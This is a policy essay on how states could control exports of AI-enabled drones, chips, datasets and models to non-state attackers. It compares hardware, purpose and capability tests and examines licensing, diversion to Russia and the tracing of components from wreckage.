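The American rule allowed exporters to send drones that fly for less than an hour to most members of the Wassenaar Arrangement without a licence. Previously, they could do so only for Australia, Canada and Britain. The stated reason was "broad foreign availability", meaning that other countries sold the same thing. The Bureau of Industry and Security expected the change to save 30 licence applications a year, so it must have been handling only a small part of the world's drone trade. A common list would remove that argument for relaxing controls,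 but only if China applied it too.

Two states can control the same item but set different thresholds. The American and Chinese control lists both include spraying drones, which farmers use on crops but which someone could misuse to spread a harmful agent. The American entry covers drones with tanks larger than 20 litres, and the Chinese entry covers those with tanks larger than 80 litres. A farm drone with a 50-litre tank therefore falls under the American entry but not the Chinese spraying entry. Under the American rules, close allies can now receive such a drone without an individual licence.

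China's list covers certain radio equipment that allows a single ground station to control more than ten aircraft. This criterion fits the worry about swarms better than flight time does. Companies that stage drone displays would be most affected; Russell mentions shows with more than 3,000 centrally controlled drones. The entry would be less useful against drones that need no radio link.

Another option is to control quantities. Russell points to American rules on how much uranium an individual may buy or possess. A drone regime could leave single purchases alone and require checks on anyone who buys, say, more than 20 in a year. This would fit the Sahel study's finding that groups run short of drones before they run short of tactics. It would not stop a lone attacker with one drone. Farm cooperatives and companies that run drone shows would also have to register.

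The small computers that run AI on board a drone are harder to single out. The best-known are Nvidia's Jetson boards, which are also used in robots and industrial cameras, and one has been found in a Russian drone. Many companies make small computers that can run a modest vision model, so a buyer who can't get one brand can try another. Strict licensing would inconvenience robotics firms, universities and hobbyists, while an armed group needs only one board per drone. Control could become easier if weapon makers move to dedicated chips with the AI built in, because a chip with a single military purpose would be easier to put on a control list than a general-purpose computer. Russell expects that such chips could also shrink autonomous weapons to a few centimetres.

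### Large chips, data and models

The chips in data centres come from far fewer companies. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, notes that many steps in their supply chain have only one to three companies. Each of the dual-use goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. Buyers can't easily replace the chips either. But an armed group has no use for thousands of them unless it wants to train a large model, and it can download one instead. Controls on these chips can affect non-state attackers only indirectly, by influencing which models exist and who may release them. The burden would fall on scientific research and commercial AI, which use the same chips.

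Khlaaf and colleagues think regulators should look at data, because what an AI system has learned distinguishes it from others. They suggest limits on sharing or selling data that supports military intelligence, surveillance and command systems, and note that American munitions lists may already cover some of it. A target-recognition model needs labelled pictures of its targets, and some collections of these pictures have no plausible civilian purpose. One example is Zhousidun, a dataset of Chinese origin made for training a model to find radars and missile components on American and allied destroyers.

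The purpose test works fairly well for selected and labelled data. SIPRI explains that a basic learning algorithm has too many uses to count as "required" for a weapon, but that the developer's aim becomes clearer as data is selected and labelled. Many arms producers also collect and label their own data or commission a private set, so the suppliers are identifiable and know what they are making. Licensing such data would place little burden on civilians. It may also have little effect on armed groups, because a group that attacks lorries or crowds doesn't need pictures of destroyers, and many ordinary datasets include cars and people. SIPRI concludes that controls can't cover every transfer of widely useful data and models without seriously disrupting AI development and trade.

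Personal data would be even harder to restrict. Khlaaf and colleagues warn that commercial models contain personal information that can help someone find and target people, and they propose removing it from the training data. That would protect people from surveillance as well as attack, but developers would have to rebuild most commercial models, because they collected the data from across the web and from brokers.

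General-purpose models are a different kind of item because only a few of their many skills are dangerous. Belfield counts five to ten companies at the frontier, but there are many more suppliers once open-weight models come close to the same ability. A licence requirement for all general-purpose models would harm almost any civilian use of AI. Nobody needs such a model to fly a drone into a building, but one might greatly help a criminal who wants to break into a company's network, or an individual with scientific ambitions and no laboratory training.

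The companies already use capability thresholds internally. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes Anthropic's, which include significantly helping people with basic technical backgrounds to make or obtain and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The cyber threshold is the ability to greatly improve or automate "sophisticated destructive cyber attacks". Words such as "significantly" leave much to the company's judgement, and the review found that most of these thresholds had no numbers. Two companies could test the same model and disagree about whether it crosses a threshold, so a licensing officer would need more precise criteria.

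*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) tries to derive risk thresholds from expected harm. Its method estimates how a model would change the chance and size of an attack through each possible route, and accounts for how the developer releases the model. The paper proposes a minimum threshold for cyber risk, though with large uncertainties. For biology, it reports that data are scarcer and that a key input is missing, namely experts' estimates of how much a model helps at each stage of an attack. The regime could therefore probably write an entry for cyber risk before one for biological risk.

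Finally, the regime would restrict technical assistance, which any experienced pilot or engineer can supply. SIPRI notes that the Wassenaar Arrangement's definition of technology includes such assistance. Armed groups need it badly, since the Gao attack is thought to have required thousands of hours of pilot training. An existing group of trainers is hard to replace quickly, but the most important trainers may work for governments. Russell cites a report that Iran's Quds Force trained militants to modify commercial drones. Licensing would not have prevented this, because the Iranian government would have licensed its own force. Broad controls would also burden universities and the support staff of legitimate drone companies, so the control-list entry would have to cover help with weapons rather than with drones in general.

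### A definition of weaponisation

Lists go out of date, so drafters also need a general definition of what they want to restrict. Gupta and Reddie (2026) argue in *The LLM Mirage* that American policy never had one, and they propose a four-part definition.

- "Intentional employment or objective immediate capability" covers both the person who deliberately misuses an AI system and the system that can cause harm as it stands. Gupta and Reddie include capability because intent is difficult to prove and often comes to light too late. A model that can design a new pathogen would count even if its developer meant well.
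- "Physical, digital, or psychological harm" extends beyond explosions to attacks on data and infrastructure, and to propaganda or deepfakes at a scale meant to incite violence or disrupt civic life.
- "Asymmetric advantage in conflict" means helping a smaller force to neutralise a larger one. It can include systems for intelligence analysis, logistics or electronic warfare that injure nobody themselves. Gupta and Reddie intend it to exclude routine commercial efficiencies.
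- To "materially facilitate such effects" is to reduce the skill, time or resources that an attacker needs. The harm must be immediate or achievable with modest modification. A crop-monitoring model that needs substantial retraining before it can identify military targets doesn't qualify.

The definition deliberately leaves out computing power. It takes its focus on effects from the laws of war, under which states review a new weapon by how they expect to use it and what it will do. This makes it broad enough to cover drones, hacking and biology, but arguably too broad for a regime against non-state attackers. Software that improves an army's supply lines may shift the balance between states, a large part of Gupta and Reddie's concern, but it has little to do with terrorism. Dropping the clause on asymmetric advantage would shorten the list and lose few items that a militia could use. Similarly,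 "intentional employment" describes what a person does with a product, so it fits more naturally in criminal law than in a list of goods, while an export office can apply the half of the definition about capability.

The boundary around retraining is the most useful part for civilians and the hardest to apply. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that adapting a finished model to a new task, known as fine-tuning, typically takes less than 1% of the computation used in the original training. Retraining may therefore need little computation but still require data and expertise that an ordinary group lacks. The regime would have to define "substantial" in terms of money, time, skill or computation, because two export offices that chose different measures would reach different answers about the same crop model.

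### The dispute over computing power

Many existing rules set thresholds by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. President Biden's 2023 executive order, since revoked, required reports on models that took more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for those trained mainly on biological sequences. The European Union's AI Act uses 10²⁵. The order justified its thresholds by the danger of cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction, but they measured only training compute.

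Gupta and Reddie object that the models in weapons need not be large. The Ukrainian army uses drone models with millions of parameters, which Gupta and Reddie estimate are about 1,000 times smaller than the smallest language models. That ratio implies that the smallest language models have a few billion parameters, but some have fewer. The drone models run on Jetson Orin boards, which are roughly 14 times less powerful than an Nvidia H200, a leading data-centre chip. This comparison covers the hardware that runs models, and the gap in training hardware is probably wider because a leading developer trains on thousands of large chips at once. A threshold high enough to spare ordinary business would not catch models as small as the drone models.

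Their argument is also about politics. Because the US government had never specified which harm its thresholds were meant to prevent, officials could change them without showing that a danger had passed. In 2025 the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind a rule on chips and model weights, citing the burden on industry and diplomatic relations. Later that year the administration approved sales of H200-class chips to selected customers in China. Defining the harm wouldn't have prevented either decision, but the government would at least have had to argue about misuse.

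*Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026) shows a different problem with low thresholds. Puri, a researcher at RAND, examined more than 5,000 open-weight language models and found that the model size needed for a given benchmark score had fallen about tenfold in a year. He then estimated the computing power needed for digital attacks including disinformation campaigns, targeted phishing and voice-cloning fraud. Ten older data-centre chips, which cost a few thousand dollars second-hand, would provide more computing power than his upper estimate for any of these attacks.

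Puri made the same measurements for legitimate work, such as recognising objects for self-driving cars, predicting protein structures and transcribing calls, all of which needed more computing power than the attacks. A government that lowered the threshold far enough to stop the fraudsters would restrict medical researchers and call centres first. The result depends on Puri's assumption that models with fewer than 30 billion parameters can do the harmful tasks well enough, which he concedes is not fully proven. None of the attacks he studied involves a physical weapon, but the result applies more strongly to drone models because they are smaller.

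The case for regulating by compute is much stronger at the top of the range. Belfield accepts that regulating capabilities would be more direct, but points out that developers often discover them only after training a model or even after releasing it. By then someone may have stolen it. A compute threshold applies before training starts. It also leaves small developers alone, because only a few companies can afford such training, and they do it once or twice a year. Large chips are physical objects that inspectors can count. If each chip performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a fair assumption for recent chips, then 10²⁶ operations would occupy some 29,000 chips for 100 days, which is more than a terrorist group could assemble unnoticed.

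*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) adds that a test finds only the dangers its designers thought of. The paper is mainly concerned with people losing control of very powerful AI, and an early, objective limit is clearly attractive for preventing that. The argument for such a limit is weaker for terrorism, where the tasks that would help an attacker are better understood and evaluators can write tests for most of them.

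Belfield also lists developments that would undermine his case, including major improvements in algorithms and ways to train models across scattered sites. Algorithms have improved a great deal since he wrote. Anthropic has said that most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. In *backslashN's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) calls this very bad news for agreements that depend on monitoring compute. A commenter pointed out that the statement covers only most of the models and that the largest probably used more. Even so, a threshold meant to identify the few most capable models now misses many of them.

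*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes other ways in which training compute can understate a model's capability. A developer can train a small model on the outputs of a large one, and a user can get better answers from a finished model by letting it compute for longer on each question. Neither adds much to the training total. Regulators could lower the threshold to compensate, but each reduction would extend the rules to more ordinary developers.

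One possible replacement is "loss", a measure of how well a model can predict and compress text after the first stage of training. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested that laboratories agree on limits based partly on loss and not cross them until they can monitor their models better. Loss would reflect improvements in algorithms, which a count of operations misses. But Kaplan (2026) notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss doesn't depend on the later stage of reinforcement learning, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. A regime that used loss to limit skills in hacking and biology would therefore not account for much of the training that produces them.

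### Live capability tests

Gupta and Reddie want to replace fixed thresholds with continuous testing. They would build a set of tests for each dangerous task and specify the data, the measure of success, the conditions and the hardware. A chemical test would assess whether a model can help design something harmful, since reciting facts about a known agent is weak evidence of that ability. For hacking, evaluators would give the model vulnerable software in an isolated environment and record how often and how quickly it produces a working attack. Military tests would assess how well a system recognises targets with degraded sensors, or whether a group of drones completes its task after losing some members.

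Exporters of advanced AI would have to show that their products don't materially increase the risk. Chip makers would lend new hardware for testing before they received a licence, and owners of large proprietary datasets would provide a representative sample. Researchers would then try to build the most capable systems they could with them inside a secure computing facility. The scheme would keep compute limits but set them according to the test results. If researchers achieved something dangerous on mid-range chips, the Commerce Department would have to update its thresholds immediately.

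Gupta and Reddie concede that central testing can become a bottleneck that favours whoever has privileged access to it, and that developers can tune their products to the tests. They add that people will disagree about which harms to measure, and that a programme run for national security may neglect harm to civilians. As remedies, they propose narrow mandates, open methods, a right to contest results and evaluators independent of the companies.

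An international regime would have trouble relying on the proposed testers, because they are American institutions and China or Russia would hardly accept their verdict on an export. The researchers would also be creating the systems that the regime is supposed to keep scarce, so a leak from the testing facility could be worse than the exports the testing was meant to prevent. Drone models already run on small boards, and if the tests confirmed that these are enough for a dangerous task, strict application of the automatic update would put Jetson-class computers under licence, with all the civilian costs that Puri's comparison suggests.

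*NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) finds some researchers in favour of compute thresholds, some against, and others who would use them only together with closer measures of risk. Combining the two is more natural than this dispute suggests. Al Ramiah and colleagues want compute to be the trigger, but they would use broad capability tests to lower the compute limit whenever a new model matches an old one with less computation. Gupta and Reddie would instead make performance the trigger.

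The right control against non-state attacks depends on the weapon. Controls on large chips make sense for models whose danger comes from broad scientific or hacking skill, at least until someone publishes an equivalent model, but they are nearly irrelevant to drones. Capability tests suit both finished models and autonomy modules, but can only be run once the product exists. A purpose test takes few resources and works best for products whose makers know their intended use, such as targeting data and strike-drone software.

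### Three products under three tests

Suppose exporters apply to ship three products. The first is a crop-monitoring drone that flies for 45 minutes, holds steady in 25-knot gusts and carries a model that spots diseased plants. The second is a $90 autonomy module that follows vehicles. The third is a general-purpose language model that took 5 × 10²⁵ operations to train and whose developer plans to publish its weights.

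| Product | Hardware threshold | Purpose test | Capability test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crop-monitoring drone | Listed | Not listed | Not listed |
| Vehicle-following module | Not listed | Depends on the design | Listed if it performs well |
| General-purpose model | Listed at 10²⁵, not at 10²⁶ | Not listed | Depends on its skills |

The hardware threshold covers the farmer's drone because of its battery and its stability in wind. Under the American entry, the drone could go to most Wassenaar members without a licence but would need one for many other destinations. A Chinese exporter would apply for a certificate. If the same drone could fly for only 29 minutes, neither endurance rule would apply, although its AI would be identical. The purpose test doesn't restrict the drone because its maker designed it for crops. The capability test doesn't restrict it either, as long as its model can't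 recognise military targets without substantial retraining. Gupta and Reddie use this same case to mark their boundary.

The language model is above the European threshold but below the old American one, so whether a threshold covers it depends on the number chosen. It does not meet the purpose test because it was not designed for weapons, and publishing its weights would probably also bring it under the public-domain exemption. Only a capability test could distinguish a harmless model of this size from one that reliably breaks into networks.

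The module matters most for drone attacks, but a chip or compute threshold would not cover it. Under a purpose test, the TFL-1 would be listed because its maker built it for strike drones, but a nearly identical device for filming rally cars would not. Whether a device was listed would then depend on what the exporter said about its customers. A capability test would list both, which is safer but would require the film company to get a licence too. The military tests that Gupta and Reddie propose would partly solve this problem, because they measure performance under jamming and with degraded sensors. Film crews rarely need a tracker that works in those conditions, but rescue teams and mine inspectors sometimes do, and they would still have to apply for a licence.

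## How states would license exports and trace diverted goods

Once states agree on a control list, each government needs a way to decide who may buy the listed items and to trace where they go. National officials do both jobs in the existing export regimes, none of which has its own inspectors or courts. A regime for AI-enabled weapons would probably copy this arrangement, which works better for large weapons sold to governments than for small parts sold by the thousand.

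### The regimes it would copy

The Wassenaar Arrangement fits best because it already covers conventional arms and dual-use goods. Its 42 members include the United States, Russia, Ukraine and Türkiye, but not China or Israel, which both export drones. According to the *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025), the members reaffirmed at their December 2025 meeting that export controls help keep conventional arms and dual-use technology from terrorists. They also updated the entries for lasers, cameras and imaging sensors, and removed some temperature sensors and underwater lights that no longer had military significance. This shows that the members can keep a list of electronics up to date, but the changes they announced included no entry for AI or autonomy modules.

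The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), founded in 1987, has 35 members and divides its list of controlled items into two categories. Category I covers complete missiles and drones that can carry at least 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres, along with their major subsystems. Members apply "a strong presumption to deny" these exports whatever the buyer's purpose, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes* (2025), and they may not export factories for Category I items at all. Category II includes less sensitive parts and any other complete drone with a range of at least 300 kilometres, and members decide these exports case by case. The AI-guided Kolibri 10 Advance has a range of about 40 kilometres, far below that threshold.

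American officials chose the MTCR's payload and range thresholds in 1983 based on the harm they feared. CSIS's *A Marie Kondo Moment for MTCR* quotes a history of the negotiations in which a weapons laboratory estimated that the lightest nuclear payload a new nuclear state could build would weigh between 450 and 1,000 kilograms. The 300-kilometre range came from a map of Korea, the smallest theatre in which the officials expected such missiles to spread. Gupta and Reddie criticise compute thresholds for AI for lacking this kind of link to a specific harm. But thresholds based on a harm also go out of date, as these did when precise guidance made missiles and drones useful with much smaller, conventional warheads.

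The MTCR also controlled dual-use goods strictly. According to CSIS, the main test was whether an item could contribute to a missile programme, even if its buyer called it farm equipment. That test was workable for rocket stages, which have few other uses. Applied to AI, it would cover every camera drone that can follow a cyclist, so an AI regime would have to use the presumption of denial sparingly. It could presume denial for complete AI-enabled weapons, and for modules built for strike drones, unless the buyer is a government. States would review exports of commercial trackers case by case.

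The Australia Group is the model for chemical and biological risks. Its members, 42 countries and the European Union, harmonise their export controls and exchange technical information. Each member controls its own licensing and enforcement, as the Australia Group (2026) restated after its June meeting in Paris. The group could add an AI tool for designing toxins to its control list without states having to create a new organisation.

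### One sale, from order to delivery

A distributor abroad might order 2,000 vehicle-following modules at $90 each, for a total of $180,000, and tell the manufacturer that they are for survey drones.

The manufacturer must first determine whether the module is on the control list, which requires technical specifications and some knowledge of the law. The American entry for civilian drones, as printed in the Federal Register, includes only two kinds of related equipment: parts specially designed to turn crewed aircraft into drones, and certain engines for flight above 15,240 metres. A quadcopter module is neither, so the manufacturer could conclude that the module isn't listed, unless it was designed for strike drones.

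Existing classifications of similar hardware show how poorly the lists address this problem. NVIDIA's *export regulations* page gives export codes for the company's products "for informational purposes only" and leaves the user responsible for complying with the law. A reply in *Jetson ECCN codes*, a thread on the company's developer forum, gives the code for one older Jetson module as 5A992.c. This is the American category for mass-market products that contain encryption, which need an export licence for only a few destinations. The code reflects the module's ability to protect data, regardless of whether it can steer a weapon. Newer modules may have different codes.

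A catch-all control is meant to cover items that are not on the control list. Under the MTCR's version, a member must require a licence for an unlisted item if the government has told the exporter that it may be intended for a system that delivers nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. An AI regime would need different wording, because a militia's drone usually carries ordinary explosives. It would also have to require a licence when exporters themselves suspect misuse, since a government rarely knows about a $180,000 order in time to warn them. Even then, companies would have a reason not to question their customers closely, because what they learned could trigger the licence requirement.

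**Application.** If the module needs a licence, the manufacturer tells its government what it is selling, how many, to whom and for what use. American rules for advanced AI chips, reproduced by CustomsMobile, also require a purchase order, and the Bureau of Industry and Security generally limits the licence to the quantity in that order. An AI regime could copy this rule, so that a manufacturer with approval for 2,000 modules couldn't ship 5,000.

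The application is only as reliable as the buyer's disclosures. A distributor that sells to the public can't name its final customers, because most haven't ordered yet. The licensing office could grant the licence on condition that the distributor record each resale and seek approval for large ones. It would also need to add up small orders across exporters, because several of these orders can supply the same user.

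To check the end user, officials compare the names on the application with sanctions lists, look for evidence that the distributor is a real business, and ask whether a company of its size could plausibly sell 2,000 trackers. For a larger order, embassy staff might visit the premises.

Trade with Russia shows the limits of checking names against sanctions lists. The Finnish broadcaster Yle examined customs records from February 2022 onwards and found that more than 300 companies had sold Nvidia products worth at least $108 million to Russian buyers, according to TechSpot's *At least $108 million in Nvidia hardware has reached Russia* (2026). Most of the sellers appeared in the records only once. Nearly 80 have been on American or European sanctions lists at some point, so a check against those lists would have cleared the other three-quarters or so. Sales averaged very roughly $360,000 per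 seller, so the imaginary order would not stand out by its size.

TechSpot also describes a separate, much larger case from 2024, in which an Indian pharmaceutical company shipped 1,111 Dell servers to Russia in five months. The servers were worth about $300 million, and 998 of them contained Nvidia's H100 chips. An official might have become suspicious on asking why a drug company was exporting so many servers, but India's trade rules allowed the sales. Yle's $108 million total is less than the value of these servers alone, so it probably leaves out many chips that travel inside other companies' equipment.

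The government then weighs the risk before deciding whether to license the export. The MTCR guidelines list six factors for members to consider, including how the recipient will use the item and the "risk of controlled items falling into the hands of terrorist groups and individuals". If an item could contribute to a system for delivering nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, the exporting government must also get assurances from the recipient's government that the item will be used only for its stated purpose and will not be modified, copied or passed on without consent.

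These assurances are credible when the buyer is a defence ministry that will want spare parts next year. A private distributor has less to lose by breaking them, and its government may be unable or unwilling to enforce them. The exporting government also has reason to be lenient, because refusing the sale costs a domestic company $180,000 and any harm will probably happen in another country.

If a government refuses to license an export, the distributor may try a manufacturer in another country, so members need to tell each other about refusals. Under the MTCR's "no undercut" policy, all partners agree to deny an export that any one of them has denied, according to CSIS. Wassenaar's 1996 founding rules are weaker because members report refusals but may still approve a sale that another member refused. For the more sensitive dual-use goods, a member that approves a sale must inform the others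 within 60 days if any of them refused an essentially identical one in the previous three years.

A useful notice of a license denial identifies the buyer, the item, the quantity and the reason for refusal. It also needs to record the company's owners and addresses, or it becomes useless when the same people apply under a new company name. The notice doesn't bind suppliers outside the regime, such as those in China, which belongs to neither the Wassenaar Arrangement nor the Missile Technology Control Regime. Russia does belong to Wassenaar, so Russian officials would be able to read a notice about a front company that buys parts for Russian drones. An AI regime might need separate channels for intelligence about armed groups that a member supports.

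At shipment, customs officers need an accurate description, a product code and the final destination to match the goods to the licence. But they open few parcels, so misdescribed goods can get through. TechSpot reports that Russian customs figures showed imports of Intel processors falling by 95% in 2024, while one Russian computer maker said it had bought more than 120,000 processors that year, about 30% more than the year before. Either that company was very unusual or many processors entered under some other description.

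Goods can also pass through several countries whose authorities each see only part of the journey. RBC-Ukraine's *Russia purchased more than €100 million worth of Nvidia chips* describes Nvidia computer equipment that left Türkiye for Mayak, a St Petersburg company under EU sanctions. Documents name the Finnish firm Finnlife as a logistics intermediary. Finnlife's owner denies breaking sanctions and says that EU customs authorities cleared all its shipments.

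Months after delivery, an official from the exporting country might visit the distributor and ask to see the stock. The Missile Technology Control Regime makes the exporting government responsible for ensuring that a Category I item is used only for its stated purpose, and the United States applies enhanced monitoring to some of the military drones it sells. Inspectors can check a large drone in a hangar by its tail number.

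By the time an inspector visits, though, the distributor may have sold all 2,000 modules, and its customers may have fitted them inside drones in a dozen provinces. The inspector can check the sales records against a sample of customers, which would expose a distributor that had invented its clients. If the buyer is an army, the modules are destroyed along with the drones. An officer could sell 30 modules and report them among 300 that exploded on the front line, and inspecting the remaining stock would not reveal the sale.

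### What the Security Council already requires

Resolution 1540 is the only one of these instruments that binds all 193 UN members. The Security Council adopted it in April 2004 under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which lets the Council impose legal obligations. It places three main obligations on states. They must not support non-state actors that try to obtain or use nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or their means of delivery. They must pass and enforce laws that forbid non-state actors to make, acquire, transport or use these weapons or means of delivery, and the laws must also cover attempts, assistance and financing. They must secure related materials and control their export, transit and re-export, including by checking end users.

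Resolution 1540 does not cover AI-guided drones that carry explosives. It also does not cover almost any commercial drone on its own, because it defines means of delivery as missiles, rockets and other unmanned systems that can deliver nuclear, chemical or biological weapons and are "specially designed for such use". If a group loaded a crop-spraying drone with a chemical agent, its members would break the laws that the resolution requires states to have, because they used the agent. But an exporter that had sold the drone for spraying crops would not have supplied a means of delivery.

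Whether Resolution 1540 covers AI models that help with chemical or biological weapons is less clear than Nicolini suggests. The resolution defines "related materials" as materials, equipment and technology that could be used to design, develop, produce or use such weapons, provided that a relevant multilateral arrangement or a national control list covers them. If the Australia Group or a government listed a type of model, that government or a member of the group could argue that the duty to control exports applied to it. Other governments could answer that the Security Council had physical goods and technical documents in mind in 2004. The argument for applying the duty could be made for biological design tools but not for drone software.

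The resolution also contains no control list and sets no penalties. It calls on states to develop control lists "when necessary", and a committee of the Council's members collects national reports and helps to arrange assistance. A state with few customs officers can report that it has passed a law and still be unable to inspect its ports. The universal duty to legislate is worth copying for AI-enabled weapons, because it would at least make supplying an armed group a crime everywhere. Someone else would have to write the control list and pay for enforcement in poorer countries.

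The Council's other measures apply more directly to drones. Resolution 1373, passed after the September 2001 attacks, obliges states to eliminate the supply of weapons to terrorists. The arms embargo in the sanctions on Islamic State and al-Qaeda covers spare parts and training as well as weapons, and it applies to JNIM, which the Council listed in 2018. In Resolution 2370 of 2017, the Council condemned the flow of drones and their components to Islamic State, al-Qaeda and associated groups, and urged states to act against it. Its Counter-Terrorism Committee later issued two non-binding documents, the Delhi Declaration on new technologies in 2022 and guiding principles on terrorists' use of drones in 2023.

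The binding measures depend on who the recipient is, and UN members have never agreed on a definition of terrorism. The embargo on Islamic State and al-Qaeda does not cover a Mexican cartel with no link to either group, even if the cartel uses the same quadcopters and the same kind of bomb as JNIM. The documents that discuss drones in detail are not binding, and none of them specifies which modules customs officers should stop.

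### The American change of September 2025

On 15 September 2025 the US State Department announced that it would review requests for large drones much as it reviews those for crewed fighter aircraft. In effect this removed the MTCR's presumption of denial from these sales, although the department said it would still weigh proliferation in each case. The United States had been proposing looser drone rules to its MTCR partners since 2017. In 2020 the first Trump administration acted alone and moved certain drones that fly slower than 800 kilometres an hour from Category I to Category II. In January 2025 the Biden administration gave officials more discretion to approve Category I sales to some partners.

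According to *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales* (Kuramitsu, 2025), the department said it made the change to ensure reliable deliveries to partners and make American industry more competitive. An unnamed official said that the United States would become "the premier drone provider instead of ceding that space to Turkey and China". The change cleared the way for Saudi Arabia to buy more than 100 MQ-9s, large armed drones it had requested that spring.

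CSIS makes the best case for the change. It argues that American restraint didn't reduce demand but helped build drone industries in Türkiye, South Korea and Israel and opened the market to China. When Russia invaded in February 2022, Ukraine was flying Turkish Bayraktars because of the MTCR limits on American drones. CSIS adds that Chinese drones come without the American restrictions on use. If a government is going to buy a large drone anyway, it is better for it to buy from a seller that inspects, but only if the American government enforces its conditions on valuable customers. CSIS goes further and wants the United States to deliberately spread drones and missiles to chosen partners.

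Daryl Kimball, the director of the Arms Control Association, said before the reinterpretation that it "would be a mistake", as Wilkins reported in *Trump to Sidestep Cold War Arms Control Treaty to Sell More Drones*. In 2018, Vann Van Diepen, a former State Department official, warned that loosening the rules for drones could make it easier to justify loosening them for missiles later. Dent and Rumley, of the Washington Institute, welcome the change but also want updated non-proliferation standards and robust safeguards.

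The direct effect on armed groups is likely to be small. An MQ-9 needs a runway, trained crews and a supply of parts, so few groups could operate one even if they were given it. The greater worry is that a patron that receives better drones for its own air force can more easily spare its older ones. A Reuters story carried by ThePrint names the United Arab Emirates, the country linked to the Rapid Support Forces' drones, among those that had struggled to acquire the best American models. The risk of capture has weighed more heavily in other cases. Reuters reported that American officials had not sold or given large drones to Ukraine for fear that the technology would fall into enemy hands.

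The wording of an AI regime's rules would matter because members can avoid a strict rule by reclassifying the goods it covers. The presumption of denial was one of the strictest rules in the MTCR, but a leading member set it aside for a whole class of weapons by deciding that they resembled aircraft more than missiles. A state could likewise reclassify an autonomy module from weapon guidance to camera equipment whenever exporting it became profitable enough.

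### Tracing parts from wreckage

When a part turns up in a weapon, investigators try to trace how it got there. They photograph its markings, especially the manufacturer's name, model, serial number and date code. The manufacturer can then look up which distributor received that serial number, the distributor can look up its customer, and so on until a company has no records or refuses to answer. The date code gives the earliest date the part could have left the factory. Investigators can also start from the importer and use customs data, which can show that a supply route exists. But this data usually records a shipment's value and type without serial numbers, so it can't prove that a particular part took that route.

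The best-documented recent case involves a weapon used by a state. On 6 July 2026, a Russian Molniya drone killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine. Ukrainian officials and forensic experts concluded that the drone had chosen its own final target, according to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation. It flew in a group of about six drones, none of which was transmitting radio signals. The drones had cameras and Nvidia Jetson Orin computers, which cost a few hundred dollars, but no antennas for contact with an operator.

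The computers were not encrypted, so investigators could examine the stored terrain images the drone navigated by and code showing which objects it was trained to attack. They believe that a person programmed the drone to fly to the petrol station and that the software then looked for something like a propane tank. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* recounts that the drone failed to clear a block of flats on the way, hit a wall and exploded near people sheltering below. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS called it the first documented case of a Russian drone with fully autonomous targeting killing civilians.

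This evidence comes from one side in a war. The reporters saw the modules from two other drones, but their article does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people. Nvidia confirmed that the photographed modules were Jetson Orins. The missing antenna and the code make it likely that no operator was steering, though they can't show what the software had selected in its last seconds.

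Investigators learned much less about the supply chain than about the weapon. Izvestia Ukraine's *Американські мікрокомп'ютери Nvidia виявлено в уламках збитих російських дронів* (2026) reports that it is unknown how the boards reached the Russian arms industry. Nvidia does not sell them in Russia, but they are available second-hand, and the company has no control over those sales. Nvidia says the Jetson Orin is a consumer product for students, developers and start-ups and was never meant for military use.

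Investigators have learned a little more from other Russian weapons. They dated a Jetson Orin in an S-71M cruise missile to March 2025, so it can't be stock from before the invasion. *Nvidia AI Computers Keep Turning Up in Russian Drones and Missiles* (Jackson, 2026) reports that the V2U attack drone contained a Leetop A203, a Chinese minicomputer built around a Jetson Orin. In that case Nvidia's records might lead only to the Chinese company that bought the module, and investigators would then have to trace that company's customers. Ukrainian intelligence has named two Chinese and two Russian companies that it says helped to supply or assemble the V2U's components.

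Ukraine's military intelligence publishes a database of the foreign components it finds in weapons. By 13 November 2026 it held 6,377 records, including nine for Nvidia products across seven types of weapon. Jackson, an American lawyer, points out that one record can stand for a part found many times, so the nine records are not a count of weapons. A public database lets manufacturers recognise their own products and lets other governments warn their exporters. An AI regime could set one up cheaply.

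Investigators can also trace goods that reach non-state groups. Conflict Armament Research, a British organisation that documents weapons in war zones, spent 20 months tracing the parts of Islamic State's improvised bombs in Iraq and Syria. Its 2016 report, *Tracing the Supply of Components Used in Islamic State IEDs*, covers more than 700 components and identifies 51 companies in 20 countries that had made, sold or received them, including 13 Turkish companies. The bombs were not AI-enabled, but they contained the kind of cheap commercial electronics that an armed group would need for a drone.

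Seven Indian companies made most of the detonators, detonating cord and safety fuses documented in the study. Indian law requires a licence to export these goods, and the government had licensed their export to companies in Lebanon and Türkiye. The licensing system therefore worked as designed up to the first foreign buyer, and the goods reached Islamic State at some point after that sale. The researchers thought that small local traders were the weak point, whether or not they knew who their customers were. An autonomy module sold through a hobby shop in a border town would face the same risk of diversion, without even an export licence to start from.

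The ways Russia and Islamic State obtained goods are only a partial guide to how a smaller group would. Russia has a government's money, and Islamic State held cities with their own businesses and supply routes. A cell of five people can't set up hundreds of trading companies, but it doesn't need to if it wants only a handful of modules.

### Measures against diversion

Customer checks are worth their cost only for orders above a certain size. An hour of a compliance officer's time could cost more than the profit on a $90 module, so a shop would either stop selling single units or stop checking. On an order of 2,000, the same hour adds almost nothing to the cost of each module. This favours a rule like Russell's on bulk purchases. A group could get around it by finding enough people to buy a few units each, although each extra buyer might reveal the plan.

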